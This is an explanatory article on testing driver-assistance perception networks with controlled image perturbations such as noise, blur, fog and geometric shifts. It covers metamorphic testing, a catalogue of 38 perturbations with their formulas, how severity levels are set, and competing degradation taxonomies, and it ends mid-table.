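# Image perturbations as robustness tests for driver assistance perception, and whether retraining repairs the failures they expose

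## Driver assistance perception and what a robustness test measures

An advanced driver assistance system (ADAS) steers, brakes or accelerates a car while a human driver supervises and stays responsible. At Level 2 on the scale used by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, the system controls steering and speed at the same time, and the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. The usual example is lane keeping combined with adaptive cruise control. Many of these systems use a neural network to interpret camera images. The network can misinterpret an image that is noisy, blurred, dark or oddly coloured, even when a person could easily make out the road.

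A robustness test provokes such failures on purpose. The tester alters an image in a controlled way, for example by adding noise or lowering the brightness, and checks whether the network's output changes when it should not. Two studies from Munich have applied this method unusually broadly. In *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* (the 2025 benchmark), Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025) collected 38 kinds of image change from the literature and tested 32 of them on two networks, one working on recorded images and one driving in simulators. In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (the 2026 vehicle study), Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) then tested camera and laser-scanner perturbations on a full-size Volkswagen Passat.

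### From camera image to steering command

A camera image is a grid of pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value. The system has to compute from several hundred thousand of these values how far to turn the wheel and sometimes also how hard to accelerate.

In a modular system, one part interprets the scene, another plans a path through it, and a controller computes the commands that follow the path. The modular systems described in *Arguing Machines* (2017) use deep learning only to interpret the scene. An end-to-end system uses a single network to map images to commands. Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues favored this design in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016). They argued that engineers choose intermediate goals such as lane detection because people find them easy to interpret, which does not guarantee the best driving. They also acknowledged that no one can cleanly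 separate the layers of such a network that extract features from those that act as the controller. A tester can check a scene-interpretation module against a right answer for every image, but an end-to-end network outputs only a steering command, and a somewhat different command may be just as safe.

SegFormer is the modular example in the 2025 benchmark. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *SegFormer*, designed it for semantic segmentation, the task of assigning each pixel to a class such as road, car or pedestrian. It is a transformer, a type of network that relates each position in its input to other positions through an operation called attention. The computation runs as follows:

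- The network converts overlapping patches of the image into a grid of features at a quarter of the original resolution. Three further stages produce grids at an eighth, a sixteenth and a thirty-second. The fine grids keep edges, and the coarse ones gather context from across the scene.
- Attention over N positions costs on the order of N² operations, too many for a large image. SegFormer shortens the sequence that each position attends to by a factor R, which brings the cost down to N²/R. R is 64 in the first stage and 1 in the last.
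- A small decoder gives the four grids the same number of channels, enlarges them to quarter resolution, stacks them and outputs a score for every class at every position.

Earlier vision transformers attached a location code to each image patch, and they lost accuracy when the test images had a different resolution from the training images. SegFormer drops these codes and gets positional information from 3×3 filters instead. It comes in six sizes, from 3.8 million to 84.7 million parameters. The largest reached a mean intersection over union (IoU) of 84.0% on the validation images of Cityscapes, a set of street scenes with 19 classes. IoU is the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by their combined area, so 100% (or 1) means a perfect match. A car would also need a planner and a controller to drive using SegFormer's output, but the 2025 benchmark included neither, so it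 doesn't test driving.

DAVE-2, the end-to-end example, which Bojarski and colleagues built at NVIDIA, is much smaller, with about 250,000 parameters. After a fixed normalisation step, five convolutional layers slide small filters across the image and respond to local patterns. Three fully connected layers then combine the results into a single number, the inverse of the turning radius. The inverse is convenient because it is zero when the car drives straight, whereas the radius is infinite. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the mean squared error, which is the average squared difference between the network's steering and a human driver's.

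Recordings of human driving alone would not have been enough, because good drivers seldom stray from the lane and so provide few examples of how to return to it. The NVIDIA team therefore added images showing the road from shifted and rotated viewpoints, and labelled each with the steering that would bring the car back to its correct position within two seconds.

The name DAVE-2 now covers several similar networks, so a result for one need not hold for the others. NVIDIA's original has five convolutional and three fully connected layers and outputs only steering. The version in the 2025 benchmark also outputs throttle. Its description lists three convolutional and five fully connected layers, which may be an accidental reversal of the original numbers. The network in the 2026 vehicle study has the same layer counts as the original and also outputs only steering.

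### Operating conditions and altered images

The operational design domain (ODD) of a driving system is the set of roads, weather, light and traffic for which its makers designed it. Distribution shift is a mismatch between the images a network learned from and the images it meets in use. A condition within the ODD can still be a distribution shift. For example, the ODD may include rain even though the training set contains hardly any. Bojarski and colleagues recorded their data in clear, foggy, snowy and rainy weather, by day and by night. The driving network in the 2025 benchmark first learned on simulated roads under nominal conditions, meaning the clear weather and unaltered images that serve as a baseline, so even simulated fog is a shift for that network.

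A perturbation is a controlled change to an input image that should not change the correct answer. Testers usually apply it at five severity levels. Perturbations are practical because a program can repeat the same change on thousands of images. People discussing robustness often confuse them with adversarial perturbations and real weather.

Common perturbations follow a fixed recipe that does not depend on the network under test. An adversarial perturbation is found by searching for the pixel changes that push one particular network's output furthest wrong, and these changes are often too small for a person to notice. Failure under an adversarial perturbation shows that a bad input exists close to the original image, but gives little indication of how often a car would meet one. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*,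 deliberately measured robustness to common perturbations rather than the worst case. Robustness to one kind does not establish robustness to the other, and they found that a defence which adversarial attacks had already defeated still gave substantial protection against common perturbations.

Real weather changes the image by changing the scene itself. Fog hides distant objects more than near ones, while a simple fog filter may just lower contrast and saturation across the whole image. Rain also makes the road slippery, so the correct speed may change along with the image. Simulated weather falls between filters and real weather, with rain or fog drawn into a virtual scene. Lambertenghi and colleagues at one point call such conditions "real weather scenarios", although they are computer graphics.

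### When a changed output counts as a fault

An ordinary software test compares a program's output with a known correct result. For driving, nobody has written down the right steering angle for every possible image, and a range of angles would usually do. Metamorphic testing gets around this by checking a relation between two outputs. *DeepRoad* (2018), a paper on testing driving networks, illustrates it with the sine function. A tester who has no idea what sin(0.7) should be can still check that the program returns the same number with the opposite sign for sin(−0.7). In general, for a program p, a change f to the input and a matching change g to the output, the relation is

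p(f(x)) = g(p(x)).

In driving, f is the image perturbation and g leaves the output unchanged, so the model should give about the same steering angle for a stretch of road in rain as in fine weather.

"About" needs a number. Exact equality would raise false alarms all the time, and a very loose rule would let real faults through. Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), in *DeepTest*, settled on

(human angle − angle on the perturbed image)² ≤ λ × MSE,

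where MSE is the network's mean squared error on the original images and the tester sets λ. One of their networks had an MSE of 0.06, with steering scaled so that 1 stands for the maximum of 25 degrees. If the 0.06 is on that scale, then λ = 1 tolerates an error of √0.06, or about 6 degrees.

Suppose the road bends gently left and the human driver steered 5 degrees left. On a slightly darkened copy of the image, the network outputs 3 degrees left. The error is 2 degrees, so the network passes. On a darker copy, in which a person could still see the bend clearly, the network outputs 6 degrees right. The error is 11 degrees, which counts as a fault.

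A network that steers into the ditch on both the original and the altered image passes the plain relation, because its answers agree. The DeepTest formula catches this failure, but it requires the human label that metamorphic testing was supposed to make unnecessary. The method also assumes that altering the image leaves the right answer unchanged, which can be wrong. After a 30-degree rotation, for example, it is no longer obvious where the car should go. Tian and colleagues therefore counted faults only for transformations under which the network's average error stayed close to its error on the originals. That filter seems too blunt, because a fog effect that broke the network on nearly every image would also raise the average error and be excluded along with the large rotations.

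### Testing a component and testing a drive

A component-level test feeds recorded images to the network and scores its output, without accounting for the car's motion. Xie and colleagues ran one on SegFormer, using Cityscapes images to which they had applied 16 kinds of synthetic corruption. The largest model's mean IoU fell from 82.4% on clean images to 40.7% under artificial snow. Six versions of DeepLabv3+, an older segmentation network, scored between 12% and 19% under the same snow. Such tests are cheap and easy to repeat, and they compare networks on identical inputs.

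In a system-level test the network's output drives a simulated or real car and so determines the next image. The original DAVE-2 simulator shows the loop in a simple form. It took recorded video, passed a frame to the network, computed where the resulting steering command would have put the car, and warped the next frame to match the new position. When the virtual car drifted more than a metre from the lane centre, the simulator put it back and counted an intervention. Bojarski and colleagues charged six seconds for each, so that

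autonomy = (1 − 6 × interventions / elapsed seconds) × 100%.

Ten interventions in ten minutes give 90%.

With this kind of feedback, a tester can no longer compare outputs image by image, because once the steering differs, the clean and perturbed drives pass through different positions and yield different images. The relation therefore has to apply to the whole trip: a car that completes a road with clean images should also complete it with perturbed ones. For this reason, the main measure in the 2025 benchmark's driving tests is the success rate, the share of test drives that reach the goal without leaving the road or running out of time.

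The loop can correct a momentary error or let it grow, and we cannot predict which from a score on recorded images. *PerturbationDrive* (Leonhard, Lambertenghi and Stocco, 2026), which describes the open-source software behind both Munich studies, gives this as a reason to test in closed loop as well. On the Passat, Lambertenghi and colleagues found that some perturbations with mild effects on recorded images still caused lane departures or collisions. They also used hardware-in-the-loop testing, an intermediate set-up that replays recorded sensor data on the car's own computers. This shows whether the perturbation software runs fast enough for live use, but the car does not respond to the network's commands.

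### Early work and what it left open

*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) applied two ideas from software testing to neural networks. Neuron coverage is the share of a network's units that a set of test inputs activates, much as code coverage is the share of a program's code that its tests run. Differential testing gives the same input to several networks built for the same task and treats disagreement as a sign of error. It needs no human labels, but it misses any mistake that all the networks share. The driving tests used three variants of DAVE-2. In the best-known example, a network steers left for one image and right, into the guard rail, for a slightly darker copy. DeepXplore used the networks' gradients (how the outputs respond to each pixel) to search for changes that made the networks disagree, so its tests fall between common perturbations, such as a change in brightness,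 and adversarial ones.

DeepTest added the metamorphic relation and nine transformations, including brightness, contrast, blur, fog and rain. Tian and colleagues reported thousands of erroneous outputs from three networks that had placed well in a public contest run by the education company Udacity. They kept using neuron coverage to guide how they combined transformations, arguing that it tracks differences in the car's behaviour. The support for this is uneven, since the correlation between coverage and steering angle was 0.78 for one network but only about −0.1 for the other two.

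Hendrycks and Dietterich created common robustness benchmarks for image classifiers, though not for cars. ImageNet-C applies 15 types of algorithmic corruption, each at five severities, to a standard collection of photographs. A companion set, ImageNet-P, perturbs each picture gradually and measures whether the predictions stay stable. They found that relative robustness to corruption had hardly changed between AlexNet, from 2012, and the much more accurate ResNet. The survey *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) records a later objection that such benchmarks treat every corrupted image as completely unexpected, even when the network has met the same corruption many times. A car that has been driving through fog for an hour has an advantage over a network meeting fog for the first time, at least if the car's software can adapt.

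The 2025 benchmark paper found that earlier work had not combined a wide range of perturbations with driving tests. DeepXplore used only a few kinds of change, ImageNet-C did not concern driving, and the tools designed for cars mostly evaluated models on recorded images. The paper also criticizes DeepTest for relying on unrealistic rotations, shifts and shears, which is only partly fair because DeepTest also includes fog, rain and lighting changes. Still, no earlier study had applied a wide range of common perturbations, at graded severity, in both component and system tests.

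Lambertenghi and colleagues try to fill that gap by asking which perturbations make driver assistance systems fail, and how badly. They also ask whether further training on perturbed images repairs the failures, including in weather that was not in the network's training data.

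## The 38 image perturbations and how each is computed

To build the catalogue for the 2025 benchmark, Lambertenghi and colleagues searched Scopus (an index of peer-reviewed articles) and a large preprint archive for papers whose abstracts mention "DNN" (deep neural network), "image perturbation" and "ADAS". They found 2,943 papers, 1,814 in Scopus and 1,129 in the archive, and ranked them by citations and year of publication, giving priority to recent work. They read from the top and listed every perturbation that a paper proposed. When a paper cited other sources of perturbations, they ranked those too and added them to the queue. They stopped once ten consecutive papers had added nothing new, having found 20 relevant sources and 38 perturbations.

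The stopping rule saved the reviewers from reading nearly 3,000 papers, but it weakens their claim to have the most complete list in the literature. Heavily cited papers tend to reuse each other's perturbations, so the condition of ten papers in a row without a new one is fairly easy to meet. The reviewers could well have missed an unusual perturbation in a little-cited paper.

Many of the perturbations come from research outside driving. Contrast changes appear in ten of the 20 sources and brightness changes in eight, but others appear in only one. Dotted lines, zigzags and edge overlays come from MNIST-C, a collection of corrupted handwritten digits. Phase scrambling comes from a comparison of how people and neural networks recognise images.

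| Family | Members |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, Poisson, impulse, speckle, JPEG artifacts |
| Blur and focus | defocus, motion, zoom, Gaussian, low-pass filter |
| Weather | frosted glass, snow, fog, brightness, contrast |
| Distortion | elastic, pixelate, sample pairing, sharpen |
| Affine transformations | shear, scale, translate, rotate, reflect |
| Graphic patterns | splatter, dotted lines, zigzag, Canny edges, cutout |
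| Colour and tone | false colour, phase scrambling, histogram equalisation, white balance, greyscale, saturation, posterise |
| Generative | cycle-consistent models, style transfer |

These families follow the descriptions in the paper's text. The column headings in its overview table differ, with "focus" above the weather effects and "weather" above the distortions. In their 2026 account of the PerturbationDrive library, Leonhard and colleagues use the same eight families as the text.

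### Noise and blur

In the formulas below, x is the value of one pixel in one colour channel, from 0 (dark) to 255 (full brightness), and x′ is its value after the perturbation. Gaussian noise adds a random number to every value:

x′ = clip(x + n), with n drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

A larger σ makes the image grainier. The clip function sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 255 to 255, so strong noise also lowers contrast. A lane marking at 250 can lose a lot of brightness but gain at most 5, so its average brightness falls, while that of very dark asphalt rises.

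Poisson noise imitates the random arrival of light at the sensor, and its spread grows with the square root of the brightness. Speckle noise is multiplicative. NRTK's *Apply Basic Image Perturbations*, a guide to an open-source toolkit for testing vision models, describes it as multiplying the image by Gaussian noise, which amounts to x′ = clip(x + xn), where x is the pixel value and n is the noise. With n = 0.1, an asphalt pixel at 60 rises by 6 and a road-marking pixel at 200 rises by 20. Impulse noise turns scattered pixels very bright or very dark. JPEG artifacts seem out of place in this family because they aren't random. They appear when image compression discards fine detail block by block.

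Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood. Along a single row of pixels, the operation is

x′(i) = Σ w(k) · x(i + k), where the weights w(k) add up to 1.

The grid of weights is called the kernel, and sliding it across the image is a convolution. The low-pass filter gives every neighbour the same weight, while Gaussian blur uses weights that fall off with distance in a bell curve. Defocus blur spreads each point over a disc, as a badly focused lens does, and motion blur typically spreads it along a line. Zoom blur smears the image outward from a central point. A larger kernel gives a stronger effect.

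Suppose a row of six pixels crosses a lane marking and has the values 60, 60, 200, 200, 60, 60, where 60 is dark asphalt and 200 is the marking. A three-pixel mean filter changes the second pixel to (60 + 60 + 200)/3 ≈ 107 and the third to (60 + 200 + 200)/3 ≈ 153. If the filter repeats the end values at the ends of the row, the whole row becomes 60, 107, 153, 153, 107, 60. The average brightness stays the same, but the marking is dimmer and its edges are less sharp, because the single step of 140 on each side has become two steps of about 47.

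### Weather and the haze model

The standard model of haze mixes each pixel with the colour of the fog:

I′ = tI + (1 − t)A.

I is the clear image and I′ the hazy one. The transmission t is the fraction of light from the object that reaches the camera. The airlight A is the brightness of the fog itself, which comes from daylight scattered towards the lens. With t = 0.5 and A = 220, asphalt at 60 becomes 30 + 110 = 140, and the marking at 200 becomes 100 + 110 = 210.

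| Operation | Pixel values | Largest step between neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60, 60, 200, 200, 60, 60 | 140 |
| Three-pixel mean filter | 60, 107, 153, 153, 107, 60 | 47 |
| Haze | 140, 140, 210, 210, 140, 140 | 70 |
| Mean filter, then haze | 140, 163, 187, 187, 163, 140 | 23 |

Haze halves the step in pixel value at the edge but leaves it between the second and third pixels, while blur spreads it over two pixel borders. A simple detector that responds to steps of 50 or more would still find the marking in haze but miss it after the blur. Haze of known strength is also easy to reverse, because subtracting (1 − t)A and dividing by t restores the original values apart from rounding.

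In real fog, the transmission t varies across the image because it falls with distance. If the fog is uniform, t = e^(−βd), where d is the distance and β describes the density of the fog. If half the light gets through from an object 50 metres away, a quarter gets through from 100 metres and about 6% from 200 metres. The road just ahead of the car therefore stays fairly clear while the far end of a bend disappears. Computing t for every pixel requires the distance at each one, which an ordinary photograph does not contain.

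Lambertenghi and colleagues describe their fog filter more simply, as a reduction of the image's contrast and saturation. This reproduces part of the effect of haze on a small patch, since mixing in grey airlight lowers both. But the filter as described ignores depth, so it weakens near and far markings alike. Lowering contrast also does not by itself brighten the image towards the colour of the fog. Halving the contrast of the example row around its mean of 107 changes the asphalt to 83 and the marking to 153. The step is again 70, but the road is much darker than the 140 that haze produced. A network that depends on absolute brightness could respond quite differently to the two images.

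This simplification is common. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) note in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* that general corruption benchmarks apply approximate fog uniformly because their designers value control over realism. Research on driving and aerial images more often uses depth and scene geometry to simulate fog, as in Foggy Cityscapes, which adds fog to the Cityscapes street scenes.

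Among the other weather effects, the snow filter draws snow crystals into the image, and frosted glass imitates frost on the lens. A brightness change can simply add a constant to every pixel, while a contrast change stretches or shrinks the differences between pixels. Lambertenghi and colleagues count both as weather because light varies with the season and the time of day, such as at sunrise or sunset. A badly set exposure would alter the image in much the same way.

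### Distortions, shifts and added patterns

Distortions move or mix pixels locally. Elastic distortion shifts each pixel by a random Gaussian offset. Pixelation divides the image into blocks and replaces each pixel with its block's average. On the example row, blocks of two pixels change nothing, because the pairs (60, 60), (200, 200) and (60, 60) are already uniform. With blocks of three, both blocks average 107 and the marking disappears. The result also depends on where the blocks fall, so as the car moves, the same block size may preserve a narrow marking in one frame and weaken it in the next.

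Sample pairing picks two regions of the image at random and blends them:

R′ = (1 − α)R₁ + αR₂.

The weight α varies. At α = 0.3, for example, a patch of empty asphalt can pick up a faint copy of a lane marking from elsewhere in the image. The blend therefore weakens the original content and also adds false features, which noise and blur do not do in the same way.

Like blur, sharpening uses a kernel, but with negative weights around a large positive one. With weights −1, 3, −1, the example row becomes 60, 0, 255, 255, 0, 60 after clipping, so the marking is whiter and has black borders. Photographers use sharpening to improve pictures, but it can produce edges stronger than any in the training images.

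Affine transformations change the geometry of the whole image. A point (u, v) moves to

(u′, v′) = M(u, v) + b,

where the matrix M rotates, scales or shears and the vector b shifts. Straight lines stay straight and parallel lines stay parallel, although distances and angles can change. Shearing with u′ = u + 0.2v moves a point 100 pixels from the reference line sideways by 20 pixels, so a lane that ran straight ahead now leans. Such a lean may call for different steering, and for reasons of this kind Lambertenghi and colleagues left most of the family out of their tests. Their reflection is a looser fit than the rest. It attaches a flipped copy of the image at a certain height, which is closer to pasting than to a single affine map.

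Graphic patterns cover part of the picture. With a mask m that is 1 under the pattern and 0 elsewhere, and a pattern colour c, usually black, the operation is

x′ = (1 − m)x + mc.

Cutout inserts black rectangles that erase the pixels beneath them and leave the rest of the image intact, so the network has to infer the road from the remaining pixels. Splatter adds black patches of varying size. The Canny filter detects sharp changes in brightness and draws those edges over the image. The line perturbations are borrowed from work on handwritten digits, where a dotted line is just clutter, but a dotted line across a road may resemble a lane divider.

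### Colour, phase and generated images

To change saturation, the software converts each pixel from red, green and blue to HSV (hue, saturation and value). Value is the largest of the three channels. Saturation is the gap between the largest and smallest channel, divided by the largest. The software multiplies the saturation by a factor k and converts back, which is equivalent to

c′ = V − k(V − c)

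for each channel c, where V is the value, as long as the new saturation stays within its permitted range. A yellow marking of (200, 180, 60) has a saturation of 0.7. With k = 0.5 it becomes (200, 190, 130), and with k = 0 it becomes (200, 200, 200), identical to a white marking of the same value. Grey asphalt doesn't change at all, because its three channels are already equal. Saturation tests therefore affect yellow markings, signs, vegetation and sky while leaving much of the road surface alone.

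The false colour filter swaps, inverts or averages colour channels. White balance adjusts colours so that white areas look white. Greyscale removes colour, and posterising reduces the number of distinct values in each channel. Histogram equalisation raises contrast by spreading brightness values more evenly over the available range.

Phase scrambling is harder to picture. A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of wave patterns, some broad and some fine. Each wave has an amplitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which fixes where its crests lie. The computation has three steps:

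- Transform each colour channel into amplitudes |F| and phases φ.
- Add a random angle δ to each phase.
- Recombine the original amplitudes with the new phases and transform back: x′ = F⁻¹(|F| · e^(i(φ + δ))).

Research code hosted on GIN, a repository for scientific data, offers a version that draws the phase noise uniformly between −π and π, which covers every possible angle. Each wave keeps its strength, so the image retains its mixture of coarse and fine detail, but the crests no longer line up. An edge exists only where many waves rise at the same place, so full scrambling destroys the lane markings. A tester can keep the scene recognisable by using smaller angles.

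Generative perturbations are produced by trained networks instead of fixed formulas. A cycle-consistent model such as CycleGAN learns one network G that converts images from one domain to another, for example from sun to rain, and a second network H that converts them back. Training penalises differences between H(G(x)) and x, which makes G less likely to discard the content of the scene. Style transfer gives an image the texture and colours of an artwork. With either method, a failure could come from the driving network or from an error by the generator. Neither method was among the 32 perturbations that Lambertenghi and colleagues tested.

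### Persistent effects and changes aimed at the network

The catalogue treats each image separately. In a moving car, a raindrop on the lens covers nearly the same part of the view for many frames, while a random filter applied separately to each frame produces a pattern that keeps changing. This difference should matter for driving, because the car's inertia can smooth out some of the errors that change direction from frame to frame. A drop that hides the right-hand marking for two seconds affects 60 consecutive frames at 30 frames per second, and the errors may all be in the same direction.

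Leonhard and colleagues therefore added dynamic perturbations to the library in two forms. The first overlays a video of rain, snow, smoke, birds or glare, filmed against a green screen. The software makes the green pixels transparent and blends the rest into the camera image. A buffer matches each simulator frame to the corresponding video frame, so the snow keeps falling smoothly. The tester sets the strength by adjusting the overlay's transparency and can supply a new clip without writing code. The method works with any simulator because it alters only the finished image. But a pre-recorded clip cannot respond to the car, so its snowflakes don't seem to come faster as the car accelerates, as they would through a real windscreen.

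The second form imitates water or snow on the lens. The program stores each droplet or flake's position, size and velocity and updates them every frame with some randomness. Droplets appear as semi-transparent streaks that can slide down or merge. Flakes fall more slowly and drift further sideways.

Another extension, which Leonhard and colleagues call attention-based perturbation, limits the change to regions that the network relies on. The library finds these regions with GradCAM, a method that traces an output back to areas of the image. In its usual form, GradCAM takes the feature maps F₁, F₂ and so on from a late convolutional layer. Each map records where one filter responded. The method then computes

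a_k = the average over all positions of ∂y/∂F_k,

S = max(0, Σ a_k F_k).

y is the output under study, and a_k measures how strongly filter k increases it. S is a coarse map of the areas that increase the output. For a steering network, increasing the output means steering further to one side, so the plain formula leaves out areas that favour the other side. A tester has to account for this.

The library enlarges S to the size of the image, scales it to values between 0 and 1, and turns it into a mask m. The mask may contain all pixels above a threshold or a chosen percentage of the highest values. After removing small scattered patches, the software applies any static perturbation P inside the mask:

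x′ = mP(x) + (1 − m)x.

Testers can also choose the lowest-ranked pixels, or the same number at random, as controls to help diagnose failures. If blurring the top 10% of pixels makes the car leave the road but blurring a random 10% does not, the location of the change explains the failure better than its total area.

The library can also release droplets from the important regions and let them drift out of view, or send snowflakes across those regions repeatedly. Leonhard and colleagues cite AdvRain, an earlier attack that placed static synthetic raindrops at such points. These perturbations depend on the network under test, as adversarial ones do. They also require access to its internals, which an outside tester of a commercial system may not have.

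### Grouping by appearance and by cause

The eight families group perturbations by how they look or how a program computes them. This helps a developer learn which properties of the image a network depends on. If blur and pixelation cause failures while colour changes do not, the network probably depends on fine edges. The families are less helpful for finding which part of a car might produce such an image.

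Becker and colleagues, at the Fraunhofer IOSB research institute in Germany, classify image degradations by cause as well as by visual effect. They distinguish four stages at which a degradation can arise:

- the environment, such as fog between the camera and the scene
- the sensor and optics
- image processing, including rendering and compression
- transfer through the rest of the system, such as memory or cable faults

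The other axis consists of eleven visual effects, including noise, blur, occlusion and changes over time. The researchers combine the two axes into twelve groups. They take 59 existing operations from corruption benchmarks, studies of perceived image quality and models of camera failure, and assign them to these groups.

They argue for separating cause from appearance mainly through the example of blur. An out-of-focus lens blurs objects according to their distance. Motion blur depends on movement while the shutter is open, and smoothing by the camera's processor is often uniform across the image. A network that copes with synthetic Gaussian blur may still fail on the other kinds. However, the taxonomy only partly separates cause from appearance. It assigns both defocus and motion blur to "sensor and optics" with the effect "blur", so an engineer would still have to record the specific mechanism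 to tell them apart.

Aher (2026), in *DRIVE-C*, offers a smaller scheme designed for car cameras. The dataset consists of ten real driving clips from Michigan, each 128 frames or about 4.3 seconds long, and 600 altered copies. Each copy has one of 12 corruption types at one of five severities. The weather family contains fog, rain, snow and glare, and the optical family contains motion blur, defocus, lens occlusion and low light. The sensor family contains sensor noise, overexposure, underexposure and JPEG compression. The three schemes often disagree about the same effect:

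| Effect | Lambertenghi and colleagues | Becker and colleagues | Aher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | weather | environment; weather | weather |
| Defocus | blur and focus | sensor and optics; blur | optical |
| JPEG compression | noise | image processing; compression | sensor |
| Darkening | weather | environment or image processing; illumination | optical (low light) or sensor (underexposure) |
| Obstructed lens | graphic patterns | sensor and optics; occlusion | optical |
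| Pixelation | distortion | image processing; resolution | absent |

The choice of scheme affects how an engineer might respond to a failure on dark images. Under the 2025 scheme, it counts as a weather failure and suggests collecting training data at dusk. In DRIVE-C, the same failure could point to night driving or to a badly exposed camera, which may need different settings instead of more training. Becker and colleagues use "causal" to mean where in the imaging process a degradation arises, and they state that their framework cannot recover an image's history from its final appearance. An engineer can use the labels to decide where to look first, but would still need to check the camera itself.

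DRIVE-C pairs every corrupted frame with a clean one aligned pixel by pixel, which none of the groupings does. A tester can run a network on both frames and compare the outputs, as metamorphic testing requires. The dataset has no object boxes or segmentation labels, so it cannot supply the ground truth for an IoU score. Its ten scenes come from two days of recording, and all three night clips show urban streets.

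Aher also assigns each clip a sensor health index between 0 and 1, computed from the severity and a weight for the corruption type. The index falls steadily as severity rises, as expected from a formula based on severity, though the paper presents this as confirmation that the index works. In a more informative test, a baseline network predicted the index from the images alone. Its predictions had a correlation with the assigned values of 0.77 for underexposure and 0.73 for motion blur, but −0.16 for sensor noise and only 0.34 overall. The network also rated two clean night clips at 0.15 and 0.18, below its average of 0.28 for corrupted clips, so a car using such a monitor would tend to mistake an ordinary dark street for a failing camera.

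Grouping perturbations by cause also shows what a test suite leaves out. None of the 38 represents a fault in the transfer stage, such as corrupted memory, a damaged cable or a repeated frame. Becker and colleagues included several of these faults and found that the resulting failures can be abrupt, unlike the gradual decline that conventional perturbations tend to produce. PerturbationDrive's drifting droplets persist over time, but their cause is still in the environment or the lens.

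The causes also suggest an order for combining perturbations. The standard tests in all three schemes apply one perturbation at a time, although rain often comes with drops on the lens, and low light with motion blur. Becker and colleagues warn that the order generally changes the result. For example, applying the three-pixel mean filter after adding independent noise with σ = 30 reduces the noise to 30/√3, or about 17, while applying the filter first leaves the noise at 30. Blurring first is the realistic order, because light passes through fog and the lens before the camera's sensor adds its noise.

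## Which perturbed images are fair tests, and how strong they may be

A failure on an altered image counts against a driving network only if a person could still tell from the image what to do. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore dropped rotation, shear, reflection and the two generative methods from their catalogue of 38 perturbations, since these could produce images that were no longer valid driving scenes. They also dropped zoom blur because it took too long to compute, which left 32. For segmentation they removed translation and scaling as well, so SegFormer was tested on 30. They limited the strength of each remaining perturbation so that a person could still read the image.

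### Whether the scene keeps its meaning

The team inspected each perturbation by eye. Rotation by 180 degrees turns the road upside down, reflection duplicates parts of the scene, and shear pushes parts of it out of the frame. After such changes, even a person might not be able to give a valid driving command. CycleGAN works properly only on images like those it was trained on, and style transfer adds exaggerated textures and colours.

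This inspection mixes two requirements. The right answer should stay the same, and the image should look plausible. The metamorphic relation requires only the first. The second matters for predicting how a car will do on real roads, but the team applied it unevenly. They rejected style transfer partly for its colour shifts but kept the false colour filter, which can turn a blue sky brown. They also excluded all rotation because of what large angles do. A limit on severity could have excluded the large angles and kept small ones, such as a two-degree tilt, which leaves the road easy to follow.

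In segmentation, every pixel has a label, so if a perturbation moves the image but not the labels, the score falls even when the network's prediction is correct. Lambertenghi and colleagues considered it infeasible to move the labels too. That seems too strong, since people who train segmentation networks routinely apply the same shift to the image and the labels. The team also kept elastic distortion, although it displaces pixels in the same way. Becker and colleagues warn that scores under elastic distortion reflect both damage to the image and misplaced annotations.

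### Translation and scaling in the driving tests

Translation and scaling stayed in the lane-keeping tests, although both can change what the correct steering appears to be. Suppose a camera has a 60-degree field of view across 320 pixels. Its focal length is 160/tan 30°, or about 277 pixels. Moving the picture sideways by 32 pixels has nearly the same effect as turning the camera by arctan(32/277), or about 6.6 degrees. A shifted picture from a car pointing straight down the road therefore looks much like an unaltered picture from a car pointing 6.6 degrees off. Only the second car needs to steer back, so a network that receives only the picture can't be right in both cases unless something like a blank strip at the edge reveals the shift.

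Scaling has a similar effect on bends. Take a level camera at height h above a flat road, with focal length f. A point at distance Z and sideways position X appears at

u = fX/Z, v = fh/Z,

measured from the centre of the horizon. Enlarging the image about that centre by a factor s gives su and sv, which are the coordinates of a point with the same X at distance Z/s. A gentle bend of radius R follows X ≈ Z²/(2R), so after enlargement it looks like a bend of radius R/s². At s = 1.2 the bend looks 1.44 times as tight. A network that reads the enlarged picture correctly will steer 44% too much.

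Developers of these networks already assume that geometric changes to an image alter the correct steering. NVIDIA's team gave shifted training images new steering labels, and in the 2026 vehicle study Lambertenghi and colleagues reversed the steering label whenever they mirrored a training image. The correct steering in a metamorphic test should therefore change too. The objection to requiring unchanged steering is weaker for vertical shifts, which resemble a camera tilting up or down and mostly preserve the direction of the road.

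Both perturbations could be fair tests of a knocked camera or a wrong lens setting, which are real faults, but a failure would then point more to a missing calibration check than to weak perception. This affects the headline results, because translation produced the lowest success rate of any perturbation in one of the two simulators, at 20%. The camera perturbations in the 2026 vehicle study include no affine transformations.

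### How the five severity levels were set

To set the levels, Lambertenghi and colleagues strengthened each perturbation until they could no longer understand the scene. The setting just before that point became the maximum, c_max, and they divided the range into five uniform steps. If the range starts at zero, level k has the strength

c_k = k · c_max / 5.

Leonhard and colleagues describe the procedure in more detail. Three assessors worked independently, and their agreement determined the final threshold. The criterion is also stricter in this account, because the limit is the point where a person can no longer confidently infer an appropriate driving action. Someone may recognise a foggy street without being able to tell which way it bends. Both papers concern the same library, and it isn't clear whether the levels changed between them or only the description did.

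Neither paper reports how long the assessors looked at each image. A person studying a still picture can find a faint lane edge that a driver would miss at a glance, but a driver also sees the scene move, which makes it easier to read. The maximum perturbation strength based on the assessors' judgments could therefore be too high or too low.

The dynamic overlays, such as filmed rain or smoke, have no such limit. Their five levels run from 20% to 100% opacity, whatever the clip shows. Thick smoke at full opacity could hide the road completely and still count as level 5.

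Equal steps in a setting also need not be equal steps in effect. Suppose people can read a hazy scene until only 10% of its contrast remains. One tester divides the share of fog mixed into the image into five equal steps, and another does the same with the fog density β, at a fixed distance. They agree at level 5 but not before:

| Contrast remaining at level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
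| Equal steps in the share of fog | 82% | 64% | 46% | 28% | 10% |
| Equal steps in fog density | 63% | 40% | 25% | 16% | 10% |

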